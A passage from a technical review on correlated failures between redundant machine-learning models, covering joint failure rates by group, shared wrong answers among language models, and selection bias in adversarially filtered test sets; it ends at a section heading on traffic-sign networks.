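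For the darkest skin, the two models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than independent models would, and for the lightest skin 1.5 points less often. With two models, the gap between the observed joint failure rate and the rate expected under independence is the covariance of their failures within the group. If failures are independent and the groups are about equal in size, the standard error of this gap is at most about 1.7 points. The results are therefore compatible with independence for the lightest skin but not for the darkest.

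The dermatologists' failures were not significantly more dependent on each other for one skin tone than for another. But they were more dependent than the models' failures in every group, so a second dermatologist is not necessarily a more independent check than a second model.

An audit of each model's accuracy by skin tone could miss such a difference entirely. In a hypothetical case, two models each fail on 20% of patients in both of two equally large groups:

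| | Group 1 | Group 2 | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model fails | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Both fail | 4% | 12% | 8% |
| Both would fail if independent | 4% | 4% | 4% |

Each model appears equally accurate for both groups, and the average joint failure rate of 8% matches neither group's rate. A second opinion could correct four fifths of the errors in group 1 but only two fifths of those in group 2. An auditor can see this difference only by counting joint failures separately for each group.

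The difference between skin tones doesn't show what caused it. The lesions on dark skin may have been harder to classify, or both models may have learned from too few images of dark skin. Toups and colleagues count missed cancers and false alarms together, although a joint miss is usually much worse for the patient. They left out a third model that called nearly every lesion benign, because including it would have made almost all the joint failures missed cancers. Including it made the difference between skin tones larger.

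### How much difficulty explains

Toups and colleagues use a baseline that assumes models fail independently. They don't correct it for difficulty, because an input that is hard for people may be easy for a model, and vice versa. But in three further analyses, they test whether difficulty explains the shared errors.

In FER+, ten people labelled each face. All three services failed together more often on faces that people disagreed about, but even when everyone agreed on the label, they did so more often than they would have if they failed independently. As disagreement increases, the difference between the observed rate and the rate expected under independence grows, but their ratio shrinks, so whether dependence increases with disagreement depends on which measure is used.

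Another analysis groups the skin lesions by whether dermatologists classified them correctly. On the 356 photographs that both dermatologists got right, the two models failed together about as often as independent models would. On the 155 that both dermatologists got wrong, the models failed together more often than that. They also succeeded together more often on these photographs, which Toups and colleagues find puzzling. This has to happen if the baseline uses the models' failure rates on the same photographs, because with two models the excess of joint successes always equals the excess of joint failures. It is more interesting that the models failed about independently on lesions the experts found easy, although two dermatologists are a small sample of expert judgement.

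In the third analysis, Toups and colleagues assumed that a share α of the inputs is hard, that every service fails on those inputs at 1 + Δ times its average rate, and that failures are otherwise independent. They tried values of α from 10% to 50% and of Δ up to 5. For most datasets, the best fit had 20% or 30% of inputs hard, with failure rates on those inputs two to five times the average.

These settings can't explain all the results. For three services, the model multiplies the independent joint failure rate by

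α(1 + Δ)³ + (1 − α)(1 − αΔ/(1 − α))³

The largest ratio within the analysis's limits is 25, which occurs when α is 20%, Δ is 4, and there are no failures on easy inputs. The observed ratio is higher for three of the eleven datasets, including FLUENT. Difficulty might still explain these cases, but the hard inputs would have to be rarer, or much harder, than the analysis allowed.

Toups and colleagues could not test whether the services share training data or components, because the companies disclose too little.

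### When two language models give the same wrong answer

Language models allow a larger comparison, because public leaderboards record how hundreds of them answered the same questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two of these leaderboards, HuggingFace's and Stanford University's Helm. They counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

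| | HuggingFace | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer when both err | 42.3% | 60% |
| Same wrong answer by chance | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Increase if both come from the same company | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Increase if both have the same base architecture | 7.6 points | not recorded |
| Increase if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

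The increases come from a regression that estimates the effect of each property while holding the others constant. On Helm, the accuracy of the two models matters far more than whether they come from the same company. Some pairs are surprisingly similar. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of these. Kim and colleagues know of no published connection between the two models.

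Unlike the joint failure rate, this measure starts from the joint failures and describes what they look like. It matters for a system that compares two answers and raises an alarm when they differ, because such a system detects a joint failure only if the two wrong answers are different. With text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, it would accept a shared wrong answer on about 22% of questions.

The chance figures assume that every wrong option is equally likely to be chosen, which is seldom true of an exam. Suppose one of three wrong options attracts 75% of all errors and the other two attract 12.5% each. Two models that err independently would then choose the same wrong option 59% of the time, almost exactly the average on Helm. A tempting option thus makes models more likely to agree on a wrong answer, just as a difficult input makes them more likely to fail together. Kim and colleagues acknowledge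 that their measure ignores differences in question difficulty and the possibility that some wrong answers are closer to being right than others.

Shared judgements also matter when people depend on several companies at once. Kim and colleagues had 20 language models rate résumés and simulated a market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. Even with 20 firms using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with the 0.3% expected if each firm had picked applicants at random. Some of them may have been unsuited to the job, so their rejections were not necessarily errors.

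### Similarity and accuracy among 130 models

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combine joint failures and shared wrong answers in one measure, which they call CAPA. It extends error consistency, κ, by counting two different wrong answers as disagreement and by using the probabilities that each model gives to the options. Observed agreement, c_obs, is the average over all questions of

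Σ p₁(o) · p₂(o)

where the sum runs over the answer options o. Expected agreement is

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) · m

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct answer, and m is the average of 1 divided by the number of wrong options. CAPA is then (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp).

For example, two models each answer half of a set of four-option questions correctly, with complete confidence in every answer, and both fail on 35% of the questions. CAPA is 0.55 if they always give the same wrong answer on those shared failures, and 0.20 if their wrong answers are unrelated. κ is 0.40 in both cases because the models fail together equally often.

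Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU-Pro and Big-Bench Hard. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models were clearly more similar to each other. This was true in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro and in most tasks of Big-Bench Hard, so no single subject explains the trend.

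Similar errors can also distort the test itself if a third model grades the answers. Goel and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B judge free-text answers without seeing the correct ones. It marked 71% of the answers from a smaller model in its own family as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller model scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% against 51%). All nine judges in the study favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. If such a judge makes the same mistake as the models being tested, it counts their joint failure as a success.

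### Two explanations for the rise

Strong models may make similar errors because developers increasingly use the same training data and methods. Alternatively, strong models may have stopped failing on easy questions, so their remaining errors are concentrated on the hardest questions and those with a wrong answer key. Under either explanation, errors would become more similar as accuracy rises.

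A hypothetical test illustrates the second explanation. In this test, 80% of the questions are ordinary and 20% are hard, and all models fail independently within each kind.

| | Two weak models | Two strong models |
|---|---|---|
| Each fails on ordinary questions | 50% | 5% |
| Each fails on hard questions | 90% | 80% |
| Each fails overall | 58% | 20% |
| Both fail overall | 36.2% | 13.0% |
| Both would fail if independent overall | 33.6% | 4.0% |
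| Error correlation φ overall | 0.11 | 0.56 |

φ rises fivefold, although the strong models have nothing in common that the weak ones lack. The joint failure rate nevertheless falls by almost two thirds.

Wrong answer keys can have an even larger effect on the measure that Kim and colleagues use. Suppose that 2% of four-option questions have a wrong key, and that models answer independently and, when they err, choose at random among the options that are actually wrong. Two models that each know the right answer half the time would agree on 34% of the questions that the key marks wrong for both. Two models that each know it 95% of the time would agree on 87%, because most of the answers marked wrong for both would be correct answers to questions with a wrong key.

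Goel and colleagues tested whether difficulty explains their trend. They sorted questions by the share of models that answered correctly and calculated the average similarity at each level of difficulty. Similarity was nearly constant, rising slightly for the hardest questions. They conclude that difficulty is not a significant part of the explanation.

This conclusion doesn't follow, because it rests on an average over models of every accuracy. In the hypothetical test, φ is zero at both levels of difficulty, so a graph of similarity against difficulty would be flat, even though difficulty accounts for the entire rise from 0.11 to 0.56. The relevant comparison is between weak and strong models at the same difficulty.

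Some of their other results support common training as an explanation. Similarity rises more steeply with accuracy among instruction-tuned models, perhaps because their developers used similar instruction data. For example, CAPA between the Falcon3 transformer and Llama 3.1 8B was 0.04 for the base versions and 0.17 for the instruction-tuned versions. A Falcon3 model with a different architecture, Mamba, was more similar to the Falcon3 transformer than to Llama or Mistral models. But these comparisons involve only a few models.

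### Evidence from 2026

Most models in these two studies date from 2024 or earlier. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* finds a similar pattern among newer models that judge which of two answers is better. On RewardBench, a standard set of such pairs, frontier judges (the most capable models) were more accurate than open-weight ones, which anyone can download. The errors of frontier judges from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between judges from Google's Gemini family. The average correlation between a frontier judge and an open-weight one was only 0.07.

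That low figure could help to separate the two explanations. If frontier judges fail mainly on pairs that are hard for every model, weaker judges should fail on those pairs too. Suppose a frontier judge errs on 5% of pairs and an open-weight judge on 25%. If the open-weight judge could only guess on the pairs the frontier judge gets wrong, φ would be 0.13. If those pairs all had wrong labels, φ would be about 0.26. A φ of 0.07 would then suggest that frontier judges have weaknesses of their own. But if the open-weight judge erred on 35% of pairs, guessing on the frontier judge's errors would be enough to give a φ of 0.07. Drawing a conclusion from the correlation therefore requires knowing each judge's failure rate.

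*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* provides evidence that neither wrong answer keys nor family resemblance is the main cause of shared errors on questions that ask for rough numerical estimates. An audit flagged 5.5% of the questions as possible label errors, but removing them changed the average error per question by only 5.3%. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more similar than others. Adjusting for a common tendency related to the size of the correct answer reduced the correlation between models' errors only from 0.83 to 0.69. Because the models were small, the result doesn't show whether stronger ones share more errors.

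Joint failure rates can differ greatly between types of question. *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (2026) tests six language models on Bazi, a traditional Chinese system of fortune-telling. All six failed on 13.2% of questions about particular cases but on only 4.6% of questions about theory. All six were correct on 25.3% of the case questions and 58.8% of the theory questions, so the higher joint failure rate on cases may only mean that those questions were harder. Without each model's failure rate on each type of question, the higher joint rate is weak evidence about dependence between the models' errors.

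Questions about future events avoid most errors in the answer key because the outcome settles the answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) studies correlated forecasting errors on questions from Metaculus, a website where people predict events. But if an error is the forecast probability minus the outcome (0 or 1), every forecaster's error contains the same outcome. Suppose events happen half the time and two forecasters give probabilities that are unrelated to each other and to the outcomes, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Their errors would still have a correlation of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86. A high correlation is therefore not enough to show that forecasters reason alike.

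The format of a test can also create shared errors. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) analysed 24 models and found that, apart from overall skill, the largest common pattern in their errors was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the preference stayed with the letter. The pattern depended on one weak model, Llama-3.2-1B, so it can't explain why strong models agree. Still, a tester should rotate the options before treating the same wrong letter as a shared mistake about the subject.

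### An analysis that could separate them

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* comes closest to the necessary analysis. Among the 72 models from Helm and 451 from HuggingFace described earlier, allowing for differences in difficulty greatly weakened or reversed the correlations. Difficulty can therefore explain much of the correlation between models in general, but this result doesn't show whether it explains why the correlation increases with accuracy.

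A researcher comparing how often weak and strong pairs of models fail together would first check the answer keys, then group the questions into narrow levels of difficulty using models outside those pairs. At each level, the researcher would compare the pairs' joint failure rates, the rates expected from each model's own failures at that level, and how often both models give the same wrong answer. The baseline for matching wrong answers should reflect how often other models choose each wrong option.

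If the excess joint failures no longer increased with accuracy, a remaining pool of hard questions would be enough to explain the trend. If they still increased, strong models would have to share something that the difficulty score doesn't measure, such as training data. None of the studies described here reports this comparison with checked answer keys. The leaderboards already contain the answers, so the main work would be checking the keys.

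The comparison would need many pairs of models, because two strong models that each fail on 5% of 1,200 easy questions would both fail on only three by chance. All the pairs answer the same questions, so each added pair helps less than it would with new questions.

Even a clear result would leave one ambiguity, because a difficulty score taken from other models would also rate a question as hard if those models had all learned the same falsehood from the same websites. Questions that have verified answer keys and that most people answer correctly would be more informative, because inherent difficulty could hardly explain why strong models gave the same wrong answer to them. A more direct test would be to train otherwise identical language models on separate data, as Gottschalk and colleagues did with small image classifiers.

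## Test sets and slices chosen after the errors were seen

Joint failures are rare, so testers often build test sets and slices from inputs on which networks have already failed. This finds hard inputs quickly, but it can make the measured joint failure rate very different from the true one. This selection bias commonly arises when a tester reports the worst of many slices, collects inputs because one channel failed on them, or sorts inputs by a difficulty score that contains random error.

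### The worst of 200 slices

Suppose a test set of 10,000 images is divided into 200 separate slices of 50 images, and two networks have a true joint failure rate of 2% in every slice. A slice then contains one joint failure on average. The chance that a given slice contains five or more, and so appears to have a joint failure rate of at least 10%, is 0.32%. But the chance of finding at least one such slice among the 200 is 1 − (1 − 0.0032)²⁰⁰, or about 47%.

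The worst slice has an average measured rate of 9.1%, more than four times the true rate, even though every slice has the same true rate. With 500 images in each slice, the worst would average about 4%. The overestimate is therefore largest for small slices, which a search for rare hazards tends to produce.

A slice discovery algorithm adds to the problem because it also sets each slice's boundaries, so it can draw them around failures that are close together by chance. People can do the same, as Povyakalo and colleagues did when they divided cancers into easy and hard ones.

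Some algorithms rank small slices lower. Konforti and colleagues multiply a slice's score by 1 − exp(−N/τ), where N is the effective number of errors in the slice and τ is a constant that the user sets. This factor should keep many tiny clusters that formed by chance off the top of the list. The rest of the score measures how often the model makes the same wrong prediction in the slice and how similar the inputs are. The score doesn't provide an unbiased failure rate, because it uses the same errors that formed the slices.

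### Splitting the test set

A tester can remove the bias by searching for slices in one half of the data and measuring their failure rates in the other. The tester must fix the rule for which images belong to a slice before anyone looks at the second half. The measured rate is then unbiased, however many slices the algorithm tried. With video, the tester should keep each drive entirely within one half, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

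Splitting the data removes the bias but gives an imprecise estimate when joint failures are few. In the example, each slice has only 25 images in the second half. The slice that looked worst in the first half will have no joint failures in the second half 60% of the time, and a result of 0 out of 25 is compatible with a true rate of up to 11%.

Searching only half the data also makes the search weaker. Suppose one of the 200 slices really has a joint failure rate of 10%, while the others stay at 2%. That slice has more joint failures than every other slice 47% of the time if the tester searches all the data, but only 22% of the time if the tester searches half.

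It is usually better to search the whole test set and then collect new images that fit the description of the chosen slice. Among 200 new images, a tester would expect 20 joint failures at a true rate of 10% and four at 2%, and would seldom confuse the two rates.

If the tester looks at the second half, changes the slice and measures again, the second half has become part of the search. The harm depends on what the tester is choosing. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019) after researchers had spent about a decade tuning their models on the old ones. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and each percentage point of accuracy gained on the old ImageNet images came with about 1.1 points on the new ones. If later models had merely adapted to the old images, their advantage over earlier models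 should have shrunk on the new ones.

This result is reassuring only for accuracy over a whole test set. At the 95% confidence level, chance moves a model's accuracy on 10,000 images by at most one percentage point. In a slice of 50 images, one extra joint failure moves the joint failure rate by two points, so repeated choices among slices can distort the estimate much more.

### Bounds that hold for every slice

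A tester can widen the confidence limits until they hold for all slices at once, instead of splitting the data. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted probability of error by the number of slices. To be 95% confident about all 200 slices, the tester allows each limit an error probability of 0.05/200 = 0.00025. The tester can then report any slice, including the worst.

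| | One slice chosen in advance | Any of 200 slices |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit after no joint failures in 50 images | 5.8% | 15.3% |
| Joint failures in 50 images needed to show a rate above 2% | 4 | 7 |
| Chance that a slice with a true rate of 10% has that many | 75% | 23% |

The chance of confirming a slice that is five times worse than the others is only 23% without splitting the images in half, but splitting lowers it here to about 10%. The bad slice would have to be the worst in the first half, which happens 22% of the time, and then have at least three joint failures among its 25 images in the second half, which happens 46% of the time.

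The correction grows only slowly more severe as the number of slices increases. A tester needs about 300 images without a joint failure to show that the joint failure rate in one slice is below 1%, and about 825 per slice to show it for 200 slices at once. The larger burden is filling every slice, which takes about 165,000 images in total.

The Bonferroni correction requires a complete list of slices before the test, such as every combination of weather and road type. It doesn't work for an algorithm that chooses its own slice boundaries, because nobody can count the slices it might have returned. If the listed slices overlap, the correction is also stricter than necessary, since their failure counts tend to rise and fall together. A tester can often get narrower limits by resampling the test set many times and recording the largest error over all slices each time. This method is unreliable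 if most slices have only one or two joint failures.

### Images chosen because a network failed

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built a test set called ImageNet-A from photographs that ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, misclassifies. They downloaded photographs of 200 ImageNet classes and ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each photograph. They discarded a photograph if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They then limited how often each type of confusion could occur and picked clear images by hand. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 photographs, of which 8,925 passed the filter, 1,452 were shortlisted and 80 entered the test set. The complete set has 7,500 images.

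Hendrycks and colleagues then tested networks that had not been used in the selection. Ordinary classifiers correctly label about 90% or more of normal ImageNet photographs from these 200 classes.

| Network | Correct on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| AlexNet, an early convolutional network | 1.8% |
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.1% |
| ResNet-50, first trained on ten times as many images | 11.4% |
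| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base, a network without convolutions | 28.2% |

Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students would classify about 90% of these images correctly. They conclude that current networks share weaknesses, and the results support this, since even the best network in the table fails on 72% of the images.

ImageNet-A can't show how strongly a network's failures correlate with those of the filtering networks, because the filtering networks fail on every image by construction. If A is a filtering network, its failure indicator is constant and φ is zero divided by zero. Error consistency, κ, is 0 for any network B that gets at least one image right, because A and B agree only when B fails, which is as often as independent networks with the same failure rates would agree. A κ of 0 normally indicates independent errors, but κ would also be 0 for a newly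 trained ResNet-50 that fails together with the filtering networks on 97.8% of the images.

B's failure rate on such a set is P(B fails | A fails), further altered by the other selection steps. It is not B's failure rate in a natural hard region, such as photographs of distant dragonflies. A simple calculation shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose that difficulty θ is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that networks from one training process fail independently on any given image. If a tester keeps only the images on which m of these networks all fail, a new network fails on them with probability

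E[θ^(m+1)] / E[θ^m] = (m + 1)/(m + 2)

The new network fails on 50% of unfiltered images, 67% of those that one network got wrong, 75% of those that two got wrong and 92% of those that ten got wrong. A test set filtered by ten networks would therefore make every network from this process look much worse than it does on unfiltered images.

### Recovering the rate from one network's errors

Selecting inputs by A's failures doesn't have to bias the joint failure rate. A and B can fail together only where A fails, so a tester who runs B only on A's errors will miss no joint failures. In a random sample of 10,000 images, the first of our two pedestrian detectors fails on about 205, and the second fails on about eight of these. Multiplying the first detector's failure rate by the second's failure rate on those 205 images gives the correct joint failure rate, 205/10,000 × 8/205 = 0.0008.

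This works only if the tester records how many images went into the filter and runs B on all of A's errors or a random sample of them. For ImageNet-A, someone could have tested B on a random sample of the 8,925 dragonfly photographs that passed the filter. Hendrycks and colleagues instead picked 80 by hand. Those 80 are not a random sample, but picking by hand also removed mislabeled photographs, which would otherwise have counted as failures of both networks.

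The tester also needs to run B on some of the images that A classifies correctly. Otherwise the tester doesn't know B's overall failure rate and can't tell that eight joint failures are more than the roughly four expected if A and B failed independently.

A tester can overestimate the joint failure rate by treating images selected for one network's failures as a random sample of hard images. Suppose the tester collects hard pedestrian images on which A failed and gives them the weight of all hard images, 0.001. B fails on 80% of the collected images, so hard images appear to contribute 0.0008 to the joint failure rate. The true contribution is 0.0004, because A fails on only half of all hard images.

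*Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty* (Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2023) uses the term "adversarial benchmark contamination" for the bias that arises when people choose new test examples because earlier systems failed on them. Re-weighting by difficulty, as in the mammography example, can recover performance on the original distribution if the new test examples are drawn at random from each level of difficulty. Re-weighting fails if someone picked examples within a level because they expose a particular weakness.

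If the hard pedestrian images were an even mix of two kinds, with failure rates of 88.7% and 11.3%, the first kind would make up 88.7% of the hard images that A gets wrong, though only half of all hard images. B's failure rate on hard images would appear too high, and adjusting the share of hard images could not correct it.

Mehrbakhsh and colleagues add that the difficulty scores should come from models built with techniques older than the adversarial test set. Otherwise the models that define difficulty may have learned from the examples selected as difficult.

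### Filters made from language models

The choice of filtering network can change which system appears best. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 18 language models and four sets of questions. It used an algorithm called AFLite, which trains many simple classifiers on the internal representation of the text from one model, called the adversary, and removes the questions that most of these classifiers answer correctly.

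Stronger adversaries left harder questions. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, most models got 80% to 90% of the unfiltered questions right. On the questions left by the strongest adversary, no model got more than 45% right, while guessing among the three answers would get about 33%. The ranking of the models also changed from one adversary to the next. Phang and colleagues point out that some instability is inevitable when scores are this close, because a few questions can move a model several places.

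When the tested model and the adversary came from the same pretrained model, the tested model usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose. This drop makes the filtered questions an unfair basis for comparing models, but it is useful evidence about redundancy. Despite separate further training, the tested model still tended to fail on the questions that were hard for the adversary. Two channels that start from the same pretrained model may therefore share more failures than two that don't.

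Test sets written by hand show signs of the same effect. In the second and third rounds of writing ANLI, another set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, writers tried to invent questions that RoBERTa-Large would get wrong. A newly trained RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance on them, while most other models scored near chance. Phang and colleagues consider this evidence weaker because few such test sets exist.

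Filtering also selects questions that people disagree about. Five people had labelled each question in two of the four sets, and the stronger the adversary, the less they agreed on the questions that remained. Phang and colleagues can't tell whether these questions are difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They suggest that combining several adversaries might make the test fairer, but that wouldn't resolve the disputed labels. This is serious for a study of joint failure because wrong labels look like shared errors.

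Choosing test inputs by how models did on them can also make the models look less dependent than they are, as when *Trivial or impossible* removed the images that all networks got right or all got wrong.

### A copy of ImageNet that was harder than intended

Bias can arise even if the people who build a test set never look at a network's errors. Recht and colleagues tried to make their new ImageNet test set, ImageNet-v2, as difficult as the original. They collected candidate photographs from Flickr and showed each to at least ten paid workers, who selected the images containing a given object. The share of workers who select an image is its selection frequency, and images with a high selection frequency tend to be easier for networks too. For each class, Recht and colleagues picked ten new images whose selection frequencies matched those of the original images.

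Accuracy nevertheless fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. Recht and colleagues also built two test sets from the same candidates with higher selection frequencies, and accuracy depended strongly on this choice:

| Test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet | 0.71 | – |
| New, matched to the original | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| New, frequency at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
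| New, highest frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop in accuracy on the matched set to random error in the selection frequencies. They explain the effect with two piles of coins, one of coins that always land heads and the other of fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and looks for fair coins that match the first pile. About one fair coin in a thousand will match by landing heads all ten times, but another ten flips would show that it is fair.

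Something similar happened with the photographs. Most candidates from Flickr had lower selection frequencies than the original images, which other workers had already screened. A Flickr photograph that seven or eight of ten workers selected was therefore more likely to have reached that frequency by chance than an original image with the same result. Matching the measured frequencies produced a new set with lower true frequencies than the original images.

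Engstrom and colleagues model the effect simply. They assume that true selection frequencies follow a beta distribution, with parameters α and β among the candidates and α + 1 and β among the original images. Matching with n workers per image then produces a mixture in which a share n/(n + α + β) of the images follows the distribution of the original images and the rest follow that of the unscreened candidates. If α and β are both 2, the latter share is 29% with ten workers per image and 9% with 40.

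They then had 40 new workers judge each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new set was harder, although it had seemed slightly easier. Weighting the new images to match the originals' remeasured selection frequencies reduced the average drop in accuracy from 11.7 to 5.7 points. Judgments from 40 workers still contain some random error, so Engstrom and colleagues also estimated the drop under perfect measurement. They got 4.6 points by extrapolating from how the result changed when they left out a worker, and 3.6 points, with an uncertainty of 1.5, by modelling the random error directly. By the second estimate, the bias accounts for about 70% of the original drop.

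The new workers were paid more and had better records, and they selected more images from both sets, so the two rounds of measurement are not fully comparable. But Engstrom and colleagues also found the bias in the data that Recht and colleagues collected. When they repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points. When they matched with five workers and checked the result with the remaining workers, the selection frequency estimated from the first five was two to three points too high.

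The share of images that all 66 of Guo's classifiers got wrong was also nearly twice as high in the new set as in the original validation set. Engstrom and colleagues didn't study joint failure, but the same bias may well explain part of this increase. A tester who used the new set could therefore greatly overestimate the rate of joint failure on photographs like the original ones.

### How a noisy score creates apparent dependence

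Random error in a difficulty score also mixes easy and hard inputs within a stratum, which can make independent failures look dependent. Suppose a tester sorts images by how many of R other networks fail on them. All the networks come from the same training process and fail independently on any given image, and difficulty θ follows a beta distribution with parameters a and b. Among the images on which m of the R networks fail, Bayes' rule gives a new beta distribution, with parameters a + m and b + R − m. If μ is its mean, its variance is

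Var(θ) = μ(1 − μ) / (a + b + R + 1)

The correlation between two further networks in this stratum is the variance divided by μ(1 − μ), so

φ = 1 / (a + b + R + 1)

The result is the same in every stratum. The table compares an even spread of difficulty (a = b = 1) with a U-shaped one that gives an overall φ of 0.70, which is about equal to κ for the thirteen ResNet-18 variants on ImageNet.

| Networks used for the score | φ within a stratum, even spread | φ within a stratum, U-shape |
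|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 18 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 40 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Every correlation in the table comes from mixing images of different difficulty. With ten scoring networks, a χ² test on a stratum of 1,250 images would usually reject independence, even though the networks fail independently on each image. So if someone re-sorted Gottschalk and colleagues' images by the failures of 18 other networks, a remaining φ of 0.05 would not be evidence of a further shared weakness.

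The effect on the joint failure rate depends on the stratum. With an even spread and ten scoring networks, two networks fail together on 26.9% of the images that half of the ten got wrong, compared with 25% if their failures in the stratum were independent. On the images that all ten got right, they fail together 1.3% of the time, compared with 0.7% under independence. Assuming independence within strata would therefore cause the largest relative error on the images that look easiest.

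When a score is noisy, the same stratum can also contain a different mix of hard and ordinary images in each collection. Suppose a program flags 99% of hard pedestrian images but also 1% of ordinary ones. In actual use, where one image in a thousand is hard, only 9% of the flagged images are hard, and the two detectors fail together on 3.6% of flagged images. In a collection of night recordings where one image in ten is hard, 92% of the flagged images are hard and the joint failure rate on flagged images is 37%. A tester who measured this rate at night and multiplied it by the share of images flagged in actual use would estimate that flagged images contribute 0.0040 to the overall joint failure rate, when they actually contribute 0.0004.

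To avoid this error, the tester can have people check a random sample of the flagged images from each collection to estimate how many are really hard. More generally, a tester should select images with one set of scores and measure their difficulty with a fresh set, as Engstrom and colleagues did with new workers. Fresh scores let the tester measure how mixed the strata are, though they don't make the strata purer.

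### What slices fixed in advance can miss

A tester can avoid these biases by defining the slices before the test, using accurate records that don't depend on any network's errors. If the list of slices is short, the correction for testing several of them is also small. But the networks may fail together in a region that nobody thought to list.

This would happen in the hypothetical test set of 50,000 images with 40 joint failures, eight of them on pedestrians behind glass. A tester who had chosen fog, snow and low sun in advance would count the images with glass among the 47,800 others. The joint failure rate in that group is 0.03%, while the rate behind glass is 8%, about 240 times higher. The tester might notice that the group contains 16 joint failures when independence predicts about eight. If failures were independent, the chance of so many would be only about 1%, so the excess would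 suggest dependence, but it wouldn't show that the images with glass were the problem.

The estimate of the overall joint failure rate is unbiased even if the strata are badly chosen, provided the images in each stratum are a random sample and the weights are correct. The tester can therefore keep that estimate and separately search the 16 unexplained failures for a pattern. If the pattern appears to be pedestrians behind glass, the tester can make them a stratum in the next test before collecting any new images. Such images make up 0.2% of the original set, so the next test could include 1,000 of them with a weight of 0.002. If the true joint failure rate on these images is 8%, the test would measure it to within about two percentage points.

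## Redundant perception for trains and cars

To estimate joint failures by stratum, a tester must know the conditions in which each input arose and which channels failed on it. In two recent systems, one for trains and one for cars, several neural networks do the same perception task. The researchers counted errors over a whole test set or a whole drive and did not report them by light, weather or distance.

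### Three networks looking for the track

An autonomous train has to find its own track in the camera image before it can tell whether something is lying on the track. Jaß and Thomas (2025), in *Using N-Version Architectures for Railway Segmentation with Deep Neural Networks*, gave this task to three networks with different architectures: VGG16-UNet, MobileNet–SegNet and a deliberately small one called WCID. All three receive the same camera image and were trained on the same 10,863 images.

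Each network marks the pixels it classifies as track. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the marked track and the true track, divided by the total area they cover together. Jaß and Thomas combined the outputs in two ways. Maximum confidence voting uses the whole output of the most confident network, while pixel majority voting marks a pixel if at least two of the three networks mark it. The table compares the combined outputs with the three separate outputs on 2,328 test images.

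| Quality of the combined output | Maximum confidence | Pixel majority |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the best network | impossible | 32.0% |
| Equal to the best, or between best and middle | 56.9% | 52.1% |
| Equal to the middle, or between middle and worst | 32.7% | 15.3% |
| Equal to the worst, or below it | 10.4% | 0.6% |

Pixel majority voting does well because the networks often make different small mistakes. In one image, all three networks marked an extra piece of track to the left of the real one, but in different places, so the vote removed it.

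Jaß and Thomas don't report how often the networks fail together. They use agreement between the networks as a warning signal while the train is moving. They multiply the confidence of the combined output by the average IoU between pairs of networks, and the train slows down or stops if the result is too low. This can catch errors on which the networks differ, but if all three mark the same wrong track, they agree perfectly and there is no warning.

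Some errors were also made with high confidence. In a dark tunnel, MobileNet–SegNet found no track, with a confidence of 1.0. Jaß and Thomas count 10 images with such overconfident errors for MobileNet–SegNet, 5 for VGG16-UNet and 10 for WCID. If these errors were independent, the first two networks would both make them on about 0.02 images on average, so even one shared image would be strong evidence of dependence. From the published counts, the number of shared images could be anywhere from zero to five.

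Breaking the results down by condition would only require counting the failures again for each tag, because every test image is already tagged for properties such as weather, lighting and time of day. Jaß and Thomas left a second dataset out of the test because it had no tags. The results would still describe a single Norwegian railway line, whose recordings also supplied more than a third of the training images. Jaß and Thomas add that most of the test images show simple scenes.

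### Three networks for traffic signs

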